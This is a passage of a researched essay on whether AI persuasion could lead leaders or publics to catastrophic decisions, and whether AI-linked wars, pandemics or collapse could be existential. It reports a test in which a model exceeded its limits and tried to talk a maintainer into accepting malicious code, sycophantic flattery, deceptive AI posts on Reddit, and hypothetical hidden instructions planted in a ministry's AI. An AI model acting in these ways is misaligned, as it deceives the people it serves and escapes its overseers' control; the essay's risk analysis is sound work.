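The most important gap in this evidence is that the stakes were low. The petitions and the charity asked for things that most people consider harmless or good, and the money was a bonus that participants had just received. Someone whom a chatbot asked to hurt people would have strong reasons to refuse that these participants lacked. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically fill this gap by trying to cause real harm. They could come closer with a realistic simulation in which a bad decision costs participants their own money, but participants who knew they were in a study would still know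 that nobody would die.

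## From persuading people to a catastrophic decision

Persuasion can lead to a catastrophic action only if it reaches someone who can take that action or influence someone who can. Most people who talk to chatbots control no weapons, armies or laws. An AI system could affect the use of force through them only by slightly shifting the opinions of a great many people, which might pressure leaders or change who leads. Alternatively, it could persuade one of the few people who decide whether to use force, such as a president, defence minister or general.

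Researchers have measured mass persuasion fairly well, and so far it looks weak outside the laboratory. Persuading a decision-maker could do much more harm with far fewer conversations, but there is very little direct evidence about it.

### The links in the chain

Six things have to happen in either case, and the attempt fails if any of them doesn't.

| Link | Mass persuasion | Persuading a decision-maker |
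|---|---|---|
| Contact | The AI reaches a large share of the public | The AI gets past aides and security, or the person already uses it |
| Attention | People read and reply instead of scrolling past | A very busy person takes the time |
| Trust | People give its claims some weight | The person accepts it as an adviser, or mistakes it for somebody else |
| Changed belief | Many people move a little in the same direction | One person changes their mind about one decision |
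| Action | People vote, protest or answer polls differently | The person gives an order |
| Nobody stops it | Opponents and journalists fail to counter it, and leaders give way | Colleagues and subordinates go along |

Chatbot experiments have mostly tested whether people change their beliefs and, more recently, whether they act. Researchers recruited and paid the participants, so the chatbots didn't have to reach people or get their attention, and no colleague was there to object.

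*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many described an AI's position as fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Few people have strong feelings about when to exercise, so the effect may not hold for more serious subjects. If it does, a label saying "this is an AI" would not protect people much, and might even lower their guard.

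### Why elections don't look like the experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, searched the American midterm elections of November 2026 for signs of the persuasive effects seen in the laboratory and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful late persuasion by Republicans should have made the polls overestimate Democrats.

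A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. One campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. By those figures, about two or three in every thousand targeted voters had a conversation that long.

The advertisements are weak evidence about chatbots, since a video made with the help of software can't respond to viewers' objections. The polls aren't much better, because even if the text-message chatbots had moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average among targeted voters would have moved by only 0.17 points, which no poll could detect. The midterms do show that very few people wanted to talk to the chatbots.

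Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reaches a similar view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the hard part is getting someone's attention.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates that AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems beat expert humans in typed conversations, but Linch is judging a much wider set of skills, including building relationships and capturing attention. Linch also gives more weight to a general impression of how little AI persuasion has achieved in the world than to the experiments, and is moderately uncertain about this.

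Linch describes one exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted arguments by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts did about as well as the top 2 per cent of human users. The posts also included lies, such as claims to be from a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The readers were unpaid and outside a laboratory, but they had come to the forum to hear arguments. AI persuasion therefore seems to work in the real world when people are already willing to listen.

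### How small the mass effect is

Yale researchers had little success when they advertised on Facebook, offering people a dollar to talk about politics with an AI. The August 2026 Science news feature *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?* covered their attempt, and the Chinese technology site Huxiu summarised it in *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026). By Huxiu's account, the advertisement reached 8,000 people, of whom 73 exchanged at least two rounds of messages with the AI.

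That is 0.9 per cent. Many of the other 7,927 people probably never noticed the advertisement, so they can't all be counted as refusals, and about one in a hundred is an ordinary response rate for online advertising. The figure measures how hard it is to start a conversation with strangers, which a campaign would have to do.

If each conversation shifts opinion by 5 points on a 100-point scale, the average opinion among everyone the advertisement reached moves by 5 × 0.009, or about 0.05 points. The 13-point shift from the contest with human experts would move it by about 0.12 points. Opinions also drift back, so less than half of the change might remain after a month.

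Chen and colleagues estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that chatbots cost $48 to $74 for each voter they persuade, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot, they concluded that persuasion by chatbots probably did not yet substantially threaten democracy.

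A very small effect can occasionally decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. If 0.9 per cent of those voters had talked to a chatbot and 5 per cent of that group had switched sides, about 2,700 votes would have changed. However, both parties can buy chatbots, and nobody knows beforehand which state will be that close. For the result to be catastrophic, the winner would also have to start a war that the loser would have avoided.

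### When people come to the chatbot themselves

The calculation assumes that the persuader has to find listeners. Huxiu points out that many people already start conversations with AI, including about the news. If half the population asked a chatbot about politics, and somebody had secretly adjusted it to shift their views by half a point, the average would move by 0.25 points. That is more than five times as far as in the Facebook example, although each conversation is only a tenth as persuasive.

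Chen and colleagues worry that as people come to rely on AI systems as authoritative sources, anyone who gained control of those systems could exploit that reliance. The systems could influence people without making an argument. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny gives the example of someone who asks about dinner and is told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Huxiu also mentions an experiment in which an AI discreetly recommended one of two books, and 68 per cent of people chose that one. If they would otherwise have split evenly, the AI changed the choice of 18 people in every hundred. Most people care much less about choosing between two books than about voting, so the effect on political views would probably be smaller.

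An AI adviser that a leader already consults every day doesn't need to make contact or get the leader's attention, so it would be wrong to multiply any estimate for this case by 0.9 per cent.

The average shift is also the wrong measure when one person makes the decision. Suppose a leader's inclination to attack runs from 0 to 100, and the leader gives the order at 50. A shift of 5 points would not change the decision of a leader at 20, but it would lead a leader at 47 to start a war. Leaders are usually far below the threshold, but in a severe crisis, by definition, some are close to it. Variation between people matters too, because the outcome depends on how the person deciding reacts. Huxiu retells the case of a 45-year-old British woman whose support for harsher penalties for peaceful protesters who block roads was initially 0 out of 100. After an exchange with Claude, which made a number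 of inaccurate claims, she put her support at 84.7. She was an extreme case among more than 2,000 participants, and her answer may have meant less than it seems.

No published study has tested whether an AI adviser can change the views of serving leaders, ministers or generals who are making real decisions about force. The existing evidence therefore does not show that an AI adviser can shift a leader's view of a war by 5 points, or by any amount.

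### The reach of influence campaigns

Covert influence campaigns also indicate how much AI can help unscrupulous people sway opinion. OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds on a scale from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), a campaign at 1 stays within a single community or platform, and one at 6 provokes a policy change or some other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above 2. Tadepalli cites that report to argue that such campaigns achieve almost nothing.

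More recent cases are mixed. In June 2026, OpenAI found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Two months later, it described a Russian operation, built around a website of copied academic work, that had reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covered a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company rated Category 5, higher than any other campaign it had disrupted.

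The Russian operators ran a research centre through an invented person called Mia Clark. They hired local researchers, who apparently worked in good faith without knowing who employed them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

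In Peru, the operators posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as responsible for massacres. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports the operators' claim that some schools obeyed and sent photographs. OpenAI confirmed that stories about the events appeared in the press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to one of them. But OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for things they had not done, so the photographs may not exist.

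The second campaign, from Iran, used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The fake journalists published more after the war between the United States and Iran began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone answered. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

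These results make Tadepalli's evidence on influence campaigns out of date but do not refute his main point. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The reach came from paid researchers, a forged email and real newspapers. OpenAI thinks both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

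OpenAI can only find campaigns that use its own models, and it is likely to miss the most careful ones. It also has a commercial reason to describe its product's contribution as modest. Still, the pattern fits the experiments. Comments from strangers fail because nobody pays attention to them. An article in a familiar outlet or an instruction from the education department reaches people who already trust the apparent source, so the email to the schools didn't need a good argument.

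### Officials who ask chatbots for advice

Some senior officials have said that they consult chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used them for a second opinion, and his spokesman added that he did not enter sensitive information. Two months later Major General William Taylor, then the commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, said that he was using one to examine how he makes decisions that affect his soldiers. There is no systematic count of such use, and leaders have reasons to keep quiet about it. Leaders who don't use chatbots may still read memos by staff who do, as happened with the report on the Chinese ship's cargo.

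Language models tend to agree with the people who use them, a fault researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. The same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal quarrel with an agreeable chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace.

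A president's dispute with China is very different from a quarrel between flatmates, and a president has human advisers whose job is to disagree. But human advisers also flatter powerful people, which is one reason a leader might turn to an AI system that seems to have no career to protect. If the system flatters too, the leader gets the same bad advice and is more confident that it is neutral.

A sycophantic adviser could contribute to a catastrophic decision without changing anybody's mind. In the experiment with real petitions, chatbots got signatures mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. Similarly, a leader who has been leaning towards a strike for weeks might need only encouragement and a plan to order it. No one involved would be trying to cause a war, and the advice would count as a mistake.

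Deliberate misuse of an AI adviser would be harder but more dangerous. An intruder or insider could add a hidden instruction to a ministry's system, for example to describe a rival's military exercises as preparations for an attack. Staff would then read fluent summaries that were slightly wrong in the same direction every day. No such case involving a government is publicly known.

An AI system has already tried to manipulate a gatekeeper, though with much lower stakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which a model had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The model went outside the permitted limits and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. One incident is weak evidence of how often models would do this, or how well it would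 work on someone with a staff and a security service.

### Impersonation and fabricated evidence

Impersonating someone with authority can make persuasion much easier. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin grew suspicious when the caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, and ended the call. In mid-2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts were not very sophisticated and had failed.

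An earlier hoax without AI came closer to causing harm. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a caller who claimed to be India's foreign minister got through to President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan and threatened war. Both countries had nuclear weapons. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day, while American diplomats tried to find out what India intended. People in several governments checked the story, and neither country fired on the other. The caller used only a telephone, so impersonation was possible long before voice cloning. The case also shows that a false message can pass the first five links in the table within an hour if it arrives when people already expect the worst.

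When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, fabricated videos circulated widely. One showed a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and some Indian news outlets reported it as real. There is no sign that it influenced either government's military decisions. Governments usually know how many aircraft they have lost, because they have their own pilots, radar and satellites. A fake is more dangerous when it concerns something a government can't quickly check, such as what a rival's leader said in private.

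An official who receives a threat or an order by telephone can check whether the call is fake by hanging up and calling back on a known number. This takes a few minutes, and it helps only if officials do it when they are frightened.

### People resist on matters they care about

One objection is that people hold on to beliefs that are important to them. In the election experiments, American voters with firm views about Donald Trump moved much less than voters in Canada and Poland. The sociologist Robb Willer, whom Huxiu quotes from the *Science* feature, adds that people have studied persuasion for thousands of years, and that it may already be closer to its upper limit than its lower one. Leaders should be especially hard to persuade, because lobbyists, generals and foreign governments try to persuade them every day.

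Yet a decision about war often depends on facts the leader is unsure of, such as whether the enemy is about to attack, and the leader's beliefs about those facts can change while their values stay the same. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an informant known as Curveball made up a story about Iraqi mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and American officials presented it to the United Nations. The officials cared intensely about the subject, but many of them already believed that Iraq had such weapons, so they questioned the story less than they should have.

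Binder (2026) offers a different reply in *Persuasion as Market Making*, arguing that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interests and show them true evidence for it. A very capable AI system could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the target and whoever controls the system. The target would be right to agree, so the system would not need to overcome any resistance.

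The bargain can harm people who are not part of it. A war can benefit a ruler who would otherwise lose office, even if it is terrible for millions of people in two countries. An adviser that pointed out this benefit might persuade him to go to war without saying anything false. Most leaders are not in that position, and even a cynical one has good reason to avoid a nuclear war that he might not survive. Binder's argument therefore gives more reason to worry about conventional wars and seizures of power than about deliberate annihilation.

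### Several people have to agree

Institutions also offer protection if an AI system persuades a leader. Most grave decisions pass through cabinets, parliaments, lawyers and military staffs. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, most of John F. Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on the Soviet missile sites. After days of argument, Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. If an AI system had won over Kennedy, or any one adviser, on the first morning, a dozen sceptical people would still have had a week to think the decision through.

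This protection is real but uneven. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent, and rulers who have purged their critics hear little disagreement. The protection also depends on advisers forming their views independently. Suppose five officials must all approve an attack, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the case for it. If they judge independently, all five wrongly approve an attack about once in 3,000 crises. Now suppose they all consult the same model, which wrongly recommends an attack in 5 per cent of crises, and each official accepts such a recommendation 80 per cent of the time. All five then wrongly approve an attack about once in 60 crises, roughly fifty times as often.

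The figures are invented, but the mechanism, correlated errors, is familiar. Such errors are especially hard to notice in a meeting, where five people who reach the same conclusion seem to confirm each other. To notice the error, the leader would have to ask each of them what they had read and which model had summarised it. A government could reduce the danger by using models from different developers in different departments, though models trained on similar text may still share mistakes.

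### Could a personal AI assistant filter out persuasion?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, expects AI to protect people from persuasive AI. *Why They Disagree* breaks down the argument he made on Lex Fridman's podcast. He argues that an AI system trying to persuade you will first have to talk to your own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will block it, much as a filter blocks spam. He also argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for any attacker to keep a decisive lead.

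The argument has considerable merit. AI systems in the experiments won largely by making more claims than people could check in 15 minutes, and an assistant could check dozens of claims in seconds. A filter could also block all unsolicited messages, making it even harder for mass campaigns to reach voters. Voters with such assistants might well be harder to mislead than voters today.

The argument that an AI assistant can protect decision-makers from manipulation is weakest where it assumes that the manipulation comes from outside the assistant. An assistant can't filter out its own errors, and it won't flag its own flattery. If an outside attacker uses the same underlying model, the assistant may also share that model's blind spots. The assistant also needs a source to check claims against, which it has for a public statistic but not for a claim about what a foreign general said last night.

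Another reply, from the online discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, is that an AI system could work on a leader through close allies, constituents and social media, so much of the pressure would come through people. A leader would soon stop using a filter that blocked their own friends. The discussion also questions whether a second AI would reliably expose the first one's lies, since it may not be in a position to catch them. The discussion concerns AI systems with aims of their own, but a government that wanted to influence a rival could use the same method.

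LeCun's comparison with spam also assumes that people can recover from a few failures. A filter that stops 999 out of 1,000 attacks is excellent for email, because the message that gets through makes someone lose only a little money or time. *Why They Disagree* sets LeCun's argument beside that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that existential risks allow no second chance. LeCun is right about most persuasion, since people can change their minds again and voters can remove a government, but nobody can take back an order to launch missiles.

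## Whether these events could destroy humanity or its future

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people without being an existential catastrophe, because it would take far more to kill everyone or prevent any recovery. Public warnings about AI often give this difference little attention. In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic publicly acknowledged a chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that AI could make it easier to create biological, chemical or other weapons. Making these weapons easier to create could well lead to more deaths, but the claim that AI could kill off humanity needs a further argument about who would survive and what they could do next.

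### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for such a scenario. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, so the collapse of society didn't count. They examined only whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try to.

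| Method | What extinction would require | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Far more destruction than today's arsenals can cause | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Almost 100 per cent lethality, worldwide spread, and further attacks on communities that isolate themselves | Could not rule it out |
| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | Secret production of a few hundred million tonnes of very strong greenhouse gases | A real extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

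The nuclear finding depends on the size and spread of the human population. Nine states have a little over 12,000 warheads. RAND concluded that even if an AI system fired them all at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland.

Geoengineering is the least familiar of the three. Extra carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but factories can make much stronger greenhouse gases, some of which stay in the air for thousands of years. The RAND team treated this as a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Keeping the project secret would be very hard, though, because RAND's scenario needs at least ten thousand times as much gas as a release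 that scientists have already detected. In 2018, atmospheric scientists noticed that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes of a banned chemical a year, and others soon traced much of it to eastern China.

In all three cases, RAND found that an AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep going after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

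A mistake by an AI system seems very unlikely to cause human extinction. A false alarm might start a nuclear war, but it would not give anyone a reason to hunt down the last survivors on remote islands. A person misusing an AI system could intend to kill everyone, but they would have to want their own friends and family dead too, and be able to keep killing after the power stations had stopped.

RAND left some possibilities open. An attacker could combine methods, so a disease might not need to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where the survivors lived. The study also covers only three methods, chosen because people already regard them as threats. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that scientists first theorised about nuclear weapons only 12 years before Hiroshima. It cites the philosopher Toby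 Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that some unforeseen human activity causes an existential catastrophe by 2120. That estimate can only be a guess, because it concerns dangers that nobody has identified.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It mainly objects that a conqueror doesn't need to kill everybody. After German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. By this reckoning, taking control required killing about 0.01 per cent of the population, and whoever controls humanity can decide later whether to destroy it.

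One commenter answered that this changes the subject, since RAND deliberately asked only about techniques for killing everyone. The reply is also mainly about AI systems that take control for themselves, which requires much more than a mistake or an obedient assistant. In the Dutch example, the occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting Germany, so control would have to be worldwide and lasting to be an existential catastrophe.

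### Nuclear war and the famine after it

A large nuclear war would probably kill hundreds of millions of people directly. Maas and colleagues collect several Cold War estimates. American planners expected their 1955 war plan to kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The 1962 plan, which used the entire arsenal, would have killed an estimated 285 million in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear planning, later described projections of up to 600 million deaths, including deaths from fallout in neutral and friendly countries. That was about a fifth of the world's population at the time, and it excluded the victims of any Soviet retaliation.

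Famine could kill far more. If enough soot from burning cities rises above the level where rain washes it out, it can block sunlight and cool the Earth for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known estimate of what this "nuclear winter" would do to food supplies. They combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries, and assumed that countries would stop trading food.

In the smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 fairly small nuclear weapons, which kill 27 million people directly. The fires put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and about 255 million people have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest scenario, the United States and Russia use 4,400 weapons, which kill 360 million people directly, and 150 million tonnes of soot leave more than 5 billion without food.

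Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a similar war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would get that high and that the climate would hardly change. Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and others replied that the simulated city contained too little flammable material and that the simulation ended too soon.

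Congress asked for an independent assessment in 2021 (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) concluded that uncertainty is greatest about the fires and their smoke, and about how societies would respond. The uncertainty also accumulates from one stage to the next. Suppose the estimates of how much material burns, what share becomes soot, and what share of the soot rises high enough could each be off by a factor of two. If all three were off in the same direction, the estimated amount of soot reaching that height would be off by a factor of eight.

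*Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a post on the blog energyskeptic, notes that the assessment left out radioactive fallout and gave no death toll. At the report's launch, its committee urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study*. That is sensible advice for most purposes, but the extreme cases matter most for judging whether a nuclear war could end civilisation.

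Even the worst famine estimate leaves a few billion people alive, some of them in countries such as Australia that could still grow enough food. The number of survivors would also depend on how people responded. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on "resilient foods", which could replace part of the lost harvest. Researchers have yet to run pilot field trials of these foods under simulated nuclear winter conditions, so it isn't clear how much the foods would help. It also isn't clear that countries with spare food would share it.

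In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 4 per cent, and the chance of extinction from the same cause at about 0.07 per cent. If these rough estimates are right, about one in fifty such catastrophes would cause human extinction.

### Why a natural pandemic would probably leave survivors

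The myxoma virus, which scientists released in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits, is an example of the trade-off between lethality and spread. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains took over within a few years because rabbits that carried them lived longer and infected more others. The rabbits also evolved resistance, and Australia still has many of them.

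The trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how widely it spreads is only a tendency. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and spread almost everywhere. A fungal disease has probably wiped out about 90 species of amphibian since the 1970s, partly because hardier species carry it without dying. So a disease can cause extinction, but the necessary traits seldom occur together by chance, and no disease in recorded history has come close to wiping out humans.

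Deliberate design could change this. Natural selection favours viruses that spread, and killing is usually a side effect, but a designer could aim for both. RAND judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with almost 100 per cent lethality. But a pathogen would keep evolving after its release, as the rabbit virus did, and the designer could not control how.

Such a disease would also have to reach everybody. RAND calculated that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and suggests that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A disease that killed everyone it infected but reached only 90 per cent of people would leave about 800 million alive. Isolation can work even against a very contagious disease. In 1918 American Samoa kept ships under strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from influenza,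 while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

A laboratory accident or a badly planned experiment would be very unlikely to cause extinction, because although it might release one dangerous organism, nobody would then attack the islands that had closed their ports to keep it out. Of these routes to extinction, RAND's analysis leaves open only deliberate misuse, which requires a kind of attacker who has been extremely rare.

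It is harder to judge what would happen to the survivors. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. The population took about two centuries to recover, but farming, trade, governments and universities carried on. In the Americas, epidemics together with conquest and enslavement killed perhaps nine tenths of the Indigenous population after 1492. Many peoples survived, but the Aztec and Inca states did not. A modern society might be tougher than either because people have vaccines and know how diseases spread, but it might also be more fragile because its food and water depend on electricity and on specialists who keep the machines running.

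### Cyberattacks

80,000 Hours thinks that cyberattacks could threaten humanity's existence only through other weapons. Even the most damaging cyberattack would not come close to causing extinction on its own, but it might trigger the release of nuclear weapons or help a group steal the information it needs to make a biological weapon.

A cyberattack seems unlikely to destroy humanity or its future, mainly because it leaves people and most equipment intact. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most systems were working again within days. The damage from a deliberate attack would be harder to repair, especially if it included large power transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

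In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Center on Long-Term Risk), Martin imagines a much worse case. A self-altering computer virus spreads through an economy that runs almost entirely on AI services and disables banks, hospitals, transport and defence. Martin thinks millions of people could die in the chaos, about as many as in a major conventional war, but considers extinction very unlikely. People could restore some services by hand if enough of them still knew how.

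### Do the old figures on drone swarms still hold?

A swarm of small armed drones that choose their own targets could in principle kill a great many people. Maas and colleagues thought that swarms were unlikely to reach their threshold of a million deaths in the near term, partly because swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had suggested that a tiny killer drone might cost $100. If half the drones each killed one person and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. Killing a million would take 2 million drones and $400 million, which many governments could easily afford.

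Another reason was limited production. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. But in early 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year. These are much simpler than the aircraft in the forecast, but so are the drones in Aguirre's scenario. Maas and colleagues also accepted that motivated states might produce far more, and that the whole commercial drone industry, which sold about 5 million drones in 2020, could make an attack on this scale possible.

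So the number of drones is no longer much of an obstacle, but the other obstacles remain. Most of Ukraine's drones needed a human pilot, many failed because of jamming, and all of them had to take off fairly close to their targets. All the weapons used in the first three years of that war killed far fewer than a million people, although unprotected civilians in a city would be much easier targets than soldiers in trenches. A large state now seems able to build enough drones for a swarm attack that kills a million people, but a state that wanted to do this would probably already have nuclear weapons.

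Causing an existential catastrophe with drones would be much harder, because somebody has to build each one and bring it within range of its victims, whereas a virus makes its own copies. Drones could matter more as a way to deliver other weapons or carry out mass repression. Maas and colleagues say both uses need more research.

### Survival without recovery

RAND's question was only about extinction, but a collapse of civilisation with no recovery would also be existential.

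People who had to rebuild would inherit books, tools, scrap metal and crops that earlier farmers spent thousands of years improving. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could manage it again. There is less reason to expect them to industrialise again, because industrialisation began only once, in a country with plenty of coal near the surface. People have since used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Survivors might manage with charcoal, water power and the remaining coal, but no society has industrialised that way.

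A second disaster could also strike before the world had recovered. RAND warns that even a viable group of survivors "will be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". If recovery takes 200 years, and a natural disaster large enough to threaten a weakened population happens once every 500 years on average, the chance of at least one during the recovery is about 33 per cent. To cause extinction, the second disaster would still have to kill everyone, and people with stone tools lived through enormous volcanic eruptions. If such a disaster killed everyone one time in 100, the extra risk of extinction would be about 0.3 per cent.

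Martin describes a more troubling version in which the second disaster has the same cause as the first. AI has helped give millions of people the means to make deadly weapons, and terrorists release a virus that kills more than half the world's population. The knowledge of how to make such weapons survives, so anyone who tries to rebuild faces the same threat, with weaker governments to contain it. This case doesn't require anybody to want extinction, and the terrorists in Martin's story fail to consider that the virus might get out of control. But an attack also requires equipment and supplies, and a collapsed economy might no longer produce them, which would make another attack harder.

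Lasting tyranny could also destroy humanity's future without causing extinction. In one of Martin's scenarios, democratic governments build a surveillance system to stop terrorists from misusing AI, then gradually turn it against their own citizens and never dismantle it. Past tyrannies have ended because foreign armies defeated them, the ruler died, or soldiers and officials stopped obeying. A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies, and obedient AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials. Martin still considers this kind of outcome fairly implausible, because totalitarian states have been rare and one would have to gain control of the whole world. A mistake could not create such a regime by itself, but panic after a near-disaster might give a government an excuse to start building one.

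### How severe are the misuse scenarios?

Martin rates each scenario from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe if the scenario happens. Five of them show the range:

| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Second War | The United States and China fight over Taiwan with weapons worse than today's nuclear arms | 4 | 9 |
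| 21st Century Visigoths | Small groups gain cheap weapons of mass destruction | 5 | 8 |
| Catalytic Conflict | An AI monitoring error starts a nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |
| Cascading Collapse | A computer virus brings down an automated economy | 4 | 4 |
| Misaligned Metrics | Unreliable AI systems spread everywhere and cause many smaller harms | 7 | 2 |

Martin says the ratings come from intuition, and they don't always fit the text around them. Catalytic Conflict, the scenario that best matches a catastrophic mistake, scores 7 for severity. Yet Martin writes that nuclear wars alone probably don't threaten extinction, and stresses when discussing this scenario that people have proved resilient. Read literally, a 7 would mean that an existential outcome is more likely than not, which the evidence on survival and recovery doesn't support. The score for the Visigoths scenario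 has a similar problem, since Martin writes in the summary that the scenario seems unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by itself.

The order of the scenarios is more useful than their scores. The scenarios that most resemble a continuation of present trends do the least lasting damage. Martin has to add weapons that don't exist yet to reach the top of the scale. The 60 Second War depends on two governments building and using doomsday weapons with little military value, which Martin calls the most contentious part of the story. The idea isn't absurd, since the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for decades.

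Martin's categories grew out of a 2019 survey in which researchers divided probability among ways that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. War, misuse and "other" together received about 40 per cent of the probability. The researchers rated their confidence in their answers at 2 out of 7.

### AI as a risk factor

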